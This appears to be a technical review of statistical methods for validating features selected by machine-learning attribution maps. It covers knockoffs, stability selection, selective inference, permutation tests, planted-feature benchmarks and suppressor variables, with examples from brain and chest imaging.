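Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, shuffled all but six of the 4,088 genes in a dataset on vitamin production in 115 bacterial samples. They then fitted a lasso and tuned it by cross-validation. The resulting model included 14 of the shuffled genes. Tuning a model for prediction therefore does not keep noise out of its feature set.

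Shuffled features can be too weak a comparison, though. A real but irrelevant gene may score highly because it is correlated with a relevant one, and shuffling destroys that correlation. Knockoffs avoid this problem because they are synthetic features designed to have correlations similar to those among the real ones. Software generates them without using the labels, so they carry no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain.

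Gyawali and colleagues combined knockoffs with neural networks. In the basic version, the network receives each feature along with its knockoff, and the comparison is

Wⱼ = score of feature j − score of its knockoff

For an irrelevant feature, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. To keep the expected share of false selections (the false discovery rate) at or below 20%, the standard filter finds the smallest t for which

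(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.2

and selects the features with W ≥ t. Suppose six features have W of at least 5 and none has W of −5 or below. The ratio is 1/6, or 17%, so all six pass. If lowering t to 1.5 added one positive feature and one negative one, the ratio would be 2/7, or 29%, which is too high.

The guarantee requires the distribution of the features to be known, but assumes nothing about how the label depends on them. Researchers usually have to estimate that distribution, and a poor estimate weakens the guarantee. The test may also miss both features in a near-identical pair, because it detects only information that the other features lack.

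Controlling false discoveries does not make the set stable. Gyawali and colleagues found that the selected features varied considerably between training epochs. The epoch with the lowest validation loss did not always give the best selection, so they averaged scores over many good models.

### Stability selection

Selection frequencies can come with a guarantee of their own if the researcher collects them in the right way. The method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann call stability selection has three steps:

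1. Draw a random half of the subjects, and repeat this about 100 times.
2. Run the entire selection procedure on each half, selecting q of the d features on average.
3. Keep the features with a selection frequency of at least θ.

Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / [(2θ − 1) × d]

With d = 1,000, q = 50 and θ = 0.9, the bound is about 3.1. Lowering θ to 0.6 raises it to 12.5. At θ = 0.9, selecting at most 28 features per half would keep the bound below 1. The formula gives no bound for thresholds of 50% or less, such as the 20% that Choi and colleagues used for gait data.

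The proof divides the data into two halves with no subjects in common. Under the assumptions, an irrelevant feature is selected in either half with probability at most q/d. Because the halves are independent, it is selected in both with probability at most (q/d)². Over many such divisions, a feature selected in a fraction θ of the halves must be selected in both halves in at least 2θ − 1 of the divisions. For an irrelevant feature, the probability of this is at most (q/d)² / (2θ − 1), by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Summing over at most d irrelevant features gives the bound.

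The first assumption is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, which roughly means that the procedure treats them all alike. The second is that the procedure finds relevant features at least as well as random guessing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish. It is doubtful for brain scans, for instance, because some irrelevant voxels are correlated with relevant ones and others are not.

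*Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses pairs of complementary halves of the data and bounds a different quantity, the expected number of selected features that the underlying procedure rarely selects. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), these bounds need neither assumption. However, because an error here is a rarely selected feature rather than an irrelevant one, a scanner artefact that the procedure selects from almost every half would not count as an error.

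*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to include all the relevant features, but doubling q quadruples the bound. Interchangeable features split the votes among themselves, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that one can also count how often at least one member of a group is selected.

Counting subjects under one trained model violates the conditions of the proof, because the shared weights make even two separate groups of subjects dependent. In the linear example, an irrelevant feature has a 5% chance of being selected in both groups, whereas the proof requires at most 0.25%. With q = 500, d = 10,000 and θ = 0.9, the formula would give an upper bound of about 31 false selections, but with random weights all 500 would be false. To use the bound with attribution maps, researchers must retrain the model on every half, which can take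 a lot of compute for a large network.

### Testing a region on the data that selected it

Studies often use the same data to select a region from a map and to test whether that region differs from a reference. This almost guarantees a significant result. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 pixels of pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an analyst selects the 50 brightest. Their average will be about 2.1. If the analyst then tests these pixels as though they had been chosen in advance, their average will be more than 14 standard errors above zero.

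The usual remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on the other. In *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, Sankaran (2021) splits the data this way when applying stability selection to the internal features of deep networks. He trains the networks on one part and identifies the important features on the other, because using the same samples for both would exaggerate the features' importance. In the simulations, a few samples were enough to identify the important features, but training the networks on too few made the features unstable.

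Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* that splitting leaves fewer samples for the test and can't be used to evaluate a single image. Selective inference uses all the data and corrects the p-value for the selection. For example, suppose an analyst tests a difference only if it exceeds 2 standard errors, and observes 2.2. The ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.028. But among differences above 2 that arise by chance, 61% are at least 2.2, so the corrected p-value is 0.61.

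Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, 2023) extended this to regions selected from saliency maps. They used class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, and kept the pixels above a fixed threshold. The corrected p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that the map yields the same region. The method calculates this by varying the size of the difference while holding everything else about the images fixed. Most layers of a convolutional network are piecewise linear, so software can find exactly which sizes would lead to the same region.

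In one brain image without a tumour, the ordinary p-value for the selected region was 0.03 and the corrected one was 0.46. In an image with a tumour, the corrected p-value was 0.0015. On images of pure noise, the corrected test kept false positives at the intended 5%, but the ordinary test did not.

The null hypothesis for these brain images was that every pixel in the region had the same underlying brightness as the matching pixel in a reference image of a healthy person. The test assumes independent, normally distributed noise of known variance. The network affects only which region the analyst tests, and its output is not part of the hypothesis, so the correction would be equally valid for a region selected by an untrained network.

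The p-value of 0.46 means the test found no convincing difference in brightness, but the network may still have relied on the region. A small p-value would not show reliance either. It might not indicate disease, since two healthy brains differ in anatomy and a sufficiently precise test would detect the difference.

Shiraishi and colleagues compare the average brightness of the region with that of the rest of the same image. This removes the need for a reference image, but healthy brains also have brighter and darker areas.

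### Significance under input noise

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, test the attribution scores themselves. Their method, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), adds random noise to an input N times, usually 10, and computes a map each time. For each feature, the null hypothesis is that its median score is no higher than a cutoff h. If the median equals h, each score has an even chance of exceeding it, so the p-value is the probability of at least as many heads in N coin tosses:

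| Scores above the cutoff, out of 10 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.055 |

At the 5% level, a feature must exceed the cutoff in at least nine of ten maps to be selected. A second test identifies features whose median score is significantly below the cutoff, and the rest remain undecided. By default, the method sets the cutoff, h, by splitting the scores into a high and a low group, much as Otsu's thresholding does.

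The test makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and it works with any attribution method. But "significantly important" here means only that a pixel's score is reliably high when small noise of this particular kind is added to the input. An untrained network could also have such pixels, so the test does not show that the model has learned anything or depends on them.

### A permutation test on human and macaque brains

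Liu, Dey and colleagues (2026) developed a permutation test called NEOFIT in *Statistically valid explainable black-box machine learning* and used it to find brain features that distinguish the sexes. They had structural scans of 14,380 people and 592 macaques, and cortical thickness measurements for most of them. Their models were random forests whose trees can combine several features at each split. The importance scores came from these splits, not from attribution maps.

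NEOFIT trains one forest on the real labels and another on shuffled labels. For each feature, the test statistic is the share of tree pairs in which the feature ranks higher in the tree trained on real labels. The method then repeatedly shuffles the trees' importance scores to obtain a null distribution, which is much faster than training thousands of new forests. Finally, it corrects the p-values for the number of features.

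The forests reached an AUROC above 0.80 for humans and above 0.70 for macaques. Significant voxels in humans lay mainly in the amygdala, hippocampus, thalamus and occipital areas. In macaques, they included the putamen, the caudate nucleus and part of the hippocampus. For cortical thickness, 29 of 182 regions were enough to classify humans with about 70% accuracy. Matching this accuracy took about as many regions with LIME and many more with SHAP.

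The p-values may not be as exact as the title suggests. All the trees in the first forest share the same real labels, while each tree in the second gets a new shuffle. A feature that correlates with the real labels by chance in this sample will tend to rank higher throughout the first forest, and adding more trees will make this chance correlation look more significant. Counting many subjects under one model raises a similar problem. The simulations compared the accuracy of classifiers built on the selected features, but did not measure how often the test selects features when none are related to the labels. It would be slower but safer to train a whole forest on each of many shuffled sets of labels.

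The women in the human scans were also older than the men, at 39 years on average versus 31. The brain changes with age, so a feature could help to predict sex in this sample only because it reflects age. Shuffling the labels also removes their link with age, so the test can't rule this out unless the shuffling takes place within age groups. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say they cannot exclude selection bias. They also caution that the moderate accuracy raises doubts about whether the features are reliable markers.

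### Correcting for many features

Testing 10,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level gives about 500 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. When they didn't correct for the number of tests, they found brain voxels that seemed to respond.

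The common corrections differ in strictness. The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/d. Holm's starts with the smallest p-value and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05/(d − k + 1), stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both limit the chance of any false positive to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/d, and keeps the k features with the smallest p-values. For five features with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.600, Bonferroni keeps one feature, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

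Strict corrections require very small p-values, which require many randomised analyses. Liu and colleagues used Holm's correction with 50 million permutations for the voxels. This made the smallest possible p-value 0.00000002, just small enough to pass with 2.5 million features. MeTFA's default of ten maps cannot produce a p-value below about 0.001, so no pixel in a 224 × 224 image could pass a Bonferroni correction. To pass, a pixel would need at least 20 maps, with its score above the cutoff in every one.

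If each randomised analysis involves retraining a network, even a few thousand are usually out of reach. A practical alternative is to record the highest selection frequency of any feature in each shuffled analysis, and compare every real frequency with these maxima. The p-value for feature i is then

pᵢ = (1 + number of shuffled analyses whose highest frequency is at least πᵢ) / (B + 1)

This already corrects for the number of features, so 99 shuffled analyses can give a corrected p-value of 0.01 whether there are 100 features or a million. In the linear example, the highest frequency in every shuffled analysis is 100%, so no feature could pass. The test is more useful when selections are counted across models trained on different halves of the data, because chance patterns in shuffled labels are less likely to recur across halves.

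## Do the selected features match a known answer or outside evidence?

A feature set can be stable and statistically significant and still contain the wrong features. The most direct check is to run the selection on data where the correct features are known. Nobody knows all the correct features for a real disease, so researchers either build data with a known answer or turn to outside evidence.

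### Planting a known answer

For tabular data, researchers can generate the labels from a formula. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses datasets with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. For images, researchers can add a mark. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds noise or a small square to skin photographs and chest X-rays, to imitate the traces that scanners and scanning protocols leave. The mark occurs mainly in one class in the training data, so a model can use it as a shortcut, but it is equally common in both classes in the test data.

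If T is the set of planted features and S is the selected set, then

precision = |S ∩ T| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ T| / |T|

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 features, 10 of them planted, and a procedure selects 20 features, including 8 planted ones. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports recall together with the false positive rate, which is the share of irrelevant features selected. Here that rate is 12/990, or 1.2%, which is low even though 12 of the 20 selected features are irrelevant. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) uses the false discovery rate, which is 1 minus the precision, or 60% here. This rate is more informative for anyone who has to follow up on the selected features. A random set would have an average precision of |T|/d = 10/1,000, or 1%.

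### Checking that the model learned the planted feature

A planted feature is the right answer for the data, but the model may have learned something else. If the model does not use the planted feature, a correct map will leave it out. Whoever plants the feature therefore has to show that the model's output depends on that feature.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) puts a coloured square in the corner of some training photographs of dogs, then pastes the same square onto photographs of ships. The more dog photographs had the square in training, the more often the model misclassified the marked ships. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) compares accuracy on images with and without a watermark. As the share of watermarked training images rose beyond 25%, the accuracy gap grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At that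 point the model classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every clean one as a horse.

Katakam scored only correctly classified inputs, because a model may use other features when it makes a mistake. But the model may also use irrelevant features on inputs it classifies correctly. The labels contained random noise, yet the network classified every training example correctly, so it must have memorised some of the noise, probably using irrelevant features. A high score for an irrelevant feature could therefore describe the model correctly and still count as an error. On the linear task, 92% of LIME's top five features were right, compared with 80% for SHAP, 69% for integrated gradients and 25% expected by chance. On the two nonlinear tasks, no method exceeded 53%. Each class in those tasks depends on only two to four features, but the comparison used the top five or six, so some of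 the "correct" features appear to have a true score of zero.

Even when the model has learned the planted feature, a map may highlight it for another reason. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs:

| Training images | AUROC on images like these | AUROC when half of each class has a watermark |
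|---|---|---|
| Watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks had learned the shortcut. But the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three groups. Among networks trained on data with watermarks, whether the watermark was informative explained only 2–3% of the variation in its importance. If the benchmark had included only the first group, the highlighted watermark would have looked like a success for the attribution methods.

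Some of that importance may be justified, since the watermark also lowered the accuracy of networks trained without it. The effect of brightness is harder to justify. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had the high values, the networks were about as accurate as before, but GradientSHAP gave the area less importance with a watermark than without one.

A planted-feature benchmark needs a control model whose training data did not link the feature to the label. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) pairs a model trained on cars marked with a white corner square with a control trained without the square. The first model's Grad-CAM peak fell on the square in every marked image. It also fell on the empty corner in 92% of clean images, which may be correct, because the absence of the square is evidence against "car".

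### A benchmark on brain scans

Siegel and colleagues changed the prediction task and left the images unaltered. They started from measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus in about 45,000 brain scans. A network can predict this volume without using the hippocampus, for instance from the size of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities), because the two are correlated. The team therefore used regression to remove the variation that each measurement shares with the rest of the brain, and trained networks to predict what remained. Masking the target region eliminated almost all predictive accuracy, which confirmed that the information came from there.

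For each scan, a method scored a hit if the target was among its three highest-ranked regions. It scored a false alarm if any voxel more than 2 cm from the target exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores in and around the target. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, tested in four variants:

| Target | Hits, SmoothGrad | Hits, Grad-CAM | False alarms, SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP |
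|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate volume | 100% | 84% | 0% | 29–59% |
| Hippocampus volume | 99% | 6% | 0% | 41–72% |
| Putamen intensity | 99% | 0% | 1% | 26–48% |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 100% | 14% | 22% | 63–86% |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 99% | 0% | 4% | 86–99% |

The criterion is strict because a single stray voxel counts as a false alarm, but SmoothGrad usually met it. Grad-CAM's results also depended on the layer used. An earlier layer raised its hit rate for the hippocampus from 6% to 65% but lowered it for the caudate from 84% to 8%.

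These results are a good reason to distrust the precise locations that Grad-CAM or standard LRP highlights on brain scans. They don't carry over to ordinary photographs, where the same team found that Grad-CAM and LRP placed more of their scores on the object than SmoothGrad did. A method therefore needs testing on the kind of data it will be used for.

### Comparison with radiologists

For real findings in medical images, an expert's annotation is the closest substitute for a known answer. CheXlocalize is a widely used set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), three other radiologists annotated the findings separately, which gives a human benchmark.

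In the original 2022 comparison, the researchers thresholded the heat maps with Otsu's method and used the Jaccard index to measure their overlap with the outlines. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven attribution methods, but its overlap was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and 76% lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. The radiologists did not match the outlines perfectly either, and their highest average index for any finding was 0.72.

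The hit rate is more lenient because it requires only that the map's highest point fall inside the outline. Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29% worse than the radiologists'. Both figures cover only cases where the finding was present and the network had detected it. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) also includes false positives and false negatives in its overlap scores, so they are not directly comparable.

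Grad-CAM still performs worse than radiologists when applied to more recent networks. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested two networks on 520 findings from the benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

Hit rates also vary greatly between findings. The convolutional network's map hit 96% of enlarged hearts in one dataset but only 5% of pleural thickenings in another. The heart is large and in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a fixed point there would also do well on enlarged hearts and would be a useful baseline.

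A misplaced map could still be useful if it indicated that the diagnosis was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. At the hospital that supplied the training data, this measure separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48), while the network's confidence reached 0.65. In data from Vietnam, the map measure reached 0.62 and confidence 0.69. Adding the map measure to an error detector based on confidence never raised the AUROC by more than 0.011.

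*LENS*, a study of mammograms, found that the map's peak fell inside a radiologist's box for 86.5% of correct predictions but only 36.5% of incorrect ones. This is compatible with the X-ray result, despite seeming to be the opposite, because the X-ray measure was much coarser. A map can be concentrated on the chest and still miss the lesion. The mammogram measure needs a radiologist's box, which a new patient's scan would not have. Conspicuous tumours are also probably easier both to classify and to locate, which would produce the same gap between correct and incorrect predictions.

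Overlap with experts also depends on the training run. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* trained each of its chest X-ray models five times, changing only the starting weights, and the overlap varied substantially between runs. An overlap score from a single trained network is therefore a weak basis for ranking attribution methods.

### Why a mismatch may be the model's fault

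A map will miss the radiologist's outline if it correctly shows that the model relies on a shortcut, or if the model relies on the right area but the map is faulty. Overlap alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

In the 2022 comparison, for example, the network detected pacemakers, tubes and other medical devices with an AUROC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on them only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse for thin tubes. But the radiologists were also told not to outline the wires of heart monitors, so if the network relied on those wires, a correct map would have counted as a miss. Masking the outlined devices and measuring the change in the network's output would help distinguish these explanations.

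*ShapBPT* (2026) removes the uncertainty by replacing the network with an artificial model. Given a set S of visible pixels and the set G of pixels that belong to the object, the model's output is

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Revealing an object pixel always adds 1/|G|, and revealing any other pixel adds nothing. The exact Shapley scores are therefore 1/|G| for every object pixel and zero elsewhere, so any deviation from these scores is an error of the attribution method. However, this model is far simpler than a real network, and it cannot be used to test Grad-CAM because it has no internal layers.

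A close match can also mislead, because a method that mostly highlights bright or high-contrast structures will often highlight an obvious lesion whether or not the model uses it.

### Finding the same features again

When there is no known answer, researchers can check whether the same features are selected under new conditions. Vidya and colleagues found that the same kind of brain area ranked highest for autism with three different preprocessing pipelines (software that cleans and aligns the scans). This makes it unlikely that one pipeline produced the result, but all three processed scans from the same dataset.

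*A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* varied the type of model instead, but gives no figure for the overlap between its four networks' maps. The networks also shared the same 870 participants and, in each fold, the same 4,000 brain connections, which a linear classifier had preselected from 19,900. Two random lists of 100 connections share 0.5 on average by chance when drawn from all 19,900, but 2.5 when drawn from the same 4,000, so any measure of agreement should use the higher baseline.

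Results can also agree within each study but conflict between studies. In one study, the four networks all highlighted functional connections of the temporal cortex, while in the other, the three pipelines favoured visual areas in a similar sample. The studies used different attribution methods and divided the brain differently, which may explain the conflict.

An independent cohort provides stronger evidence. Researchers can test how well the original list of features predicts in the new data, or they can repeat the entire selection there without reference to the original list and compare the two lists.

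A list of selected features can predict well in a second cohort yet share few features with the list selected there. Suppose 100 of 1,000 genes respond to a disease, and any 20 of them predict it equally well. If each cohort yields a random 20 of the 100, the first list will predict as well as the second in the second cohort, but the two lists will share only four genes on average. That is ten times the overlap expected from random lists of all genes, because the selection picks only genes that respond to the disease. Even so, a laboratory that chose one gene from the first list would have an 80% chance of not finding it on the second.

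Poor accuracy on new data does not prove that the selected features are wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues tested their convolutional network on Stanford's X-rays, the share of fluid-filled lungs it detected fell from 42% to 0.8%. The network still ranked patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82, so the main problem was a decision threshold tuned at the original hospital.

Supekar and colleagues applied their original models to the new cohort instead of selecting features again. Guassi Moreira and colleagues came closer to a repeated selection with their two matched halves, but both halves came from one study and could share its scanners and recruitment biases.

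### Agreement with published literature

Many papers support their selected features by citing earlier studies of the same regions. The autism comparison identifies the volume of the third ventricle as the most important structural feature and cites earlier reports of enlarged ventricles in autism. Enlargement is a specific change in a known direction, so it is better evidence than a general link between a region and a disorder. However, the study illustrates the enlargement by comparing only correctly classified people. If a model uses large ventricles as a sign of autism, it will tend to misclassify autistic people with small ones, so leaving out misclassified people exaggerates the difference.

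Its case for the temporal cortex is weaker. The argument is that this area is involved in hearing and language, and autistic people often have difficulties with both. One could make a similar argument for many other regions. The autism literature also contains reports of both reduced and increased connectivity, so one could cite it to support a result in either direction.

Suppose an atlas divides the brain into 100 regions, and for 60 of them, at least one paper reports a link to the disorder. A random list of ten regions would contain, on average, six regions with published support, and 99% of such lists would contain at least three. An author who discusses only the three best-supported regions could therefore make almost any list look convincing.

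Researchers can address this by scoring random lists in the same way. They would fix the search terms and the criteria for support in advance, then have someone who does not know which list is real score it alongside many random ones. In the example, about 15% of random lists would have at least eight supported regions out of ten, so a real list with eight is less impressive than it sounds.

The regions in the random lists should be similar in size to those in the real list, because large regions may be easier to select and may also appear in more papers. Lists from models trained on shuffled labels would be an even better control, since they reproduce any bias the pipeline has toward certain regions. Researchers could also score the real list against the literature on another disorder. If an autism list matched the schizophrenia literature equally well, the agreement would not be specific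 to autism. Papers that used the same public dataset should not count as independent support.

The reference must also identify the features that are useful for the prediction. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks*, point out that published activation maps show where the brain is active during a task, which may not be where the activity distinguishes that task from others. They built artificial brain images of three classes, each with six active regions. Three of the six were active in every class, so a map that highlighted all six would match the activation pattern perfectly even though half of its regions carried no information about the class.

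Siegel and colleagues were more cautious about evidence from the literature. For a network that predicts age from brain scans, they compared the top-ranked regions with 17 markers of ageing from a published meta-analysis. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped strongly with the markers, but they treat this as a plausibility check, not a known answer.

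## What can a selected set show about a model's reasoning?

Papers often move from a list of selected features to a description of how the model decides. Suppose a network predicts a disease from gene activity, and genes A and B are in the consensus set. A paper might conclude that the network recognises the disease by high activity of A and B together. That conclusion contains four claims:

1. The output changes when the activity of A or B changes.
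2. Higher activity raises the output.
3. The network combines A and B within a single prediction.
4. Each gene is a sign of the disease.

Removal tests can check whether the output depends on the two genes. The other claims need evidence beyond a list of names.

### The same set, different functions

A selected set indicates where a model gets its information, but not what the model does with it. Three simple functions of two binary inputs illustrate this:

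| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three functions ignore every other feature, so a correct selection returns x₁ and x₂ each time. The average sizes of the scores may not distinguish the functions either. If the four combinations are equally common, the average absolute Shapley score is exactly 1/4 for both features under all three functions. The scores for a single input do differ between functions, but cutting and counting the maps discards this information. At (1, 1), for example, each feature scores 3/8 under AND, 1/8 under OR and −1/4 under XOR.

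Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 affects each function differently. It increases the output of AND only if x₂ is 1, and the output of OR only if x₂ is 0. Under XOR, it increases the output if x₂ is 0 and decreases it if x₂ is 1, so the rule "high activity of A indicates the disease" would be wrong half the time.

Running the model on all four combinations of two binary features would identify the function without any attribution map. The number of runs doubles with each added feature, so 20 binary features would require about a million. The number of possible functions grows even faster. Five binary features allow about 4.3 billion functions with a binary output, and nearly all of them depend on all five features.

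### Features that no prediction used together

A consensus set can also combine features from different predictions. If a model uses features A and B for half the patients and C and D for the other half, all four have a selection frequency of 50%. With a threshold of 50%, the consensus set is {A, B, C, D}, although no patient's map contains more than two of them.

A high selection threshold does not guarantee that the selected features all appear together in any map. If m features each appear in at least a share θ of the maps, all of them must appear together in at least 1 − m(1 − θ) of the maps. This minimum is 60% for two features at 80%, but zero for ten features at 90%, because each of the ten could be missing from a different tenth of the maps. A study that describes the selected features as a combination should therefore report how often they occur in the same map.

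Even features from the same map may contribute separately to a prediction, as in a model that adds up their effects. For retrained models, Apicella and colleagues treat agreement between two models' maps as evidence about which features are associated with a prediction, but make no causal claim about the models' internal mechanisms.

### Features that help the model but don't indicate the disease

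A model can depend on a feature that carries no information about the target by itself. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. One input, x₂, is noise, and the other is the target minus that noise, x₁ = y − x₂. The model f = x₁ + x₂ recovers y perfectly and gives both inputs the same weight, even though x₂ is independent of y.

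For instance, let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise be normal with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier with only x₁ is right 69% of the time, one with only x₂ is right 50% of the time, and one with both is always right.

If a disease raises blood pressure but is unrelated to age, a model that detects the disease may still need the patient's age to work out what blood pressure would be normal for them.

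The suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, constructed two measurement channels, only one of which differed between two experimental conditions. The best linear classifier gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. Selecting the top feature by gradient would therefore keep only the uninformative channel.

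Suppressors can pass most of the tests described so far. In the example with y, every well-trained linear model gives x₂ the same weight, so the selection is stable. Removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, with or without retraining. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that x₂ carries information about y once x₁ is known, so a knockoff test would also tend to select it. The model uses x₂, but x₂ is not a biomarker, because measuring it alone would reveal nothing about the disease.

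Testing each selected feature separately against the label can't distinguish a suppressor from a feature that is informative only in combination with another, because both would fail the test. For example, neither input of XOR predicts the output without the other.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that such examples make it unclear what "using a feature" means, because the perfect model's output is statistically independent of x₂. Whether the model counts as using x₂ depends on what changes. Editing the recorded value of x₂ while leaving x₁ alone changes the output by the same amount. If the noise itself changes, x₁ moves in the opposite direction and the output stays the same. Removal tests edit recorded values, so they measure only the effect of such edits.

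The same problem arises in audits for discrimination. A hiring model with a non-zero weight on sex may favour one sex, or the weight may correct for a sex-related distortion in a test score.

### The Haufe transformation

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into an activation pattern. If ŷ is the model's output, the pattern value of feature i is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

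For a model with several outputs, the general form is A = Σₓ W Σŷ⁻¹, where W contains the weights and Σₓ and Σŷ are the covariance matrices of the features and the outputs. In the example with y, the weights are (1, 1) and the pattern is (1, 0), so the suppressor's value in the pattern is zero.

The weights describe how the model combines the features to extract a signal, while the pattern describes where that signal appears in the data, which usually matters more for a biomarker. But the pattern doesn't identify the features the model uses. Suppose a third feature equals y plus unrelated noise. The perfect model doesn't use it, so the feature's weight is 0, but its pattern value is 1.

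Haufe and colleagues note that, for ordinary least-squares models, the pattern matches each feature's covariance with the label. A researcher could therefore get the same ranking without training a model.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the transformation to models that predicted self-reported ethnicity or race from brain connectivity in two cohorts. The resulting maps of brain regions had a correlation of 0.73 between the cohorts. This is good evidence that similar connections vary with the prediction in both cohorts, but it does not show that either model needs those connections.

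*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model around one input, such as the one LIME fits. It then calculates how each feature varies with that approximation's output over the training examples, giving more weight to examples near the input.

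One test of PatternLocal used a version of XOR with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is useful only for removing the disturbance d from the other two. LIME, SHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

The paper derives a score of exactly zero for x₃, but the derivation assumes that nearby examples have the same covariances as the whole dataset. In a narrow neighbourhood these covariances are weaker, and the score for x₃ is no longer zero. The score therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and a real dataset has no known answer to help a researcher choose that size.

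### What the scores cannot guarantee

Attribution scores can also mislead about whether a feature has an effect and in which direction. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees the scores for one input and must choose between two descriptions of the model, such as that the output rises or that it falls when a feature increases slightly. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linearity (if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function). Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For such methods, no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. The guaranteed probabilities of a correct answer under the two descriptions add up to at most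 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

A model with a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. Completeness then forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between:

| Output from 0 to 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1.5 at the midpoint, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |
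| Rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 at the midpoint, then rises to 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Here each function continues past 1 in the same direction. The highest-scoring feature may therefore have no local effect, while a feature with a score of zero may have a strong one. The scores are correct as comparisons with the baseline, but the user asked about small changes near the input.

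The theorem has two main conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about, as an all-black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The result concerns the worst case over all such models, so the scores may still be informative for a particular trained network, but the user has no guarantee of this without knowing more about that network.

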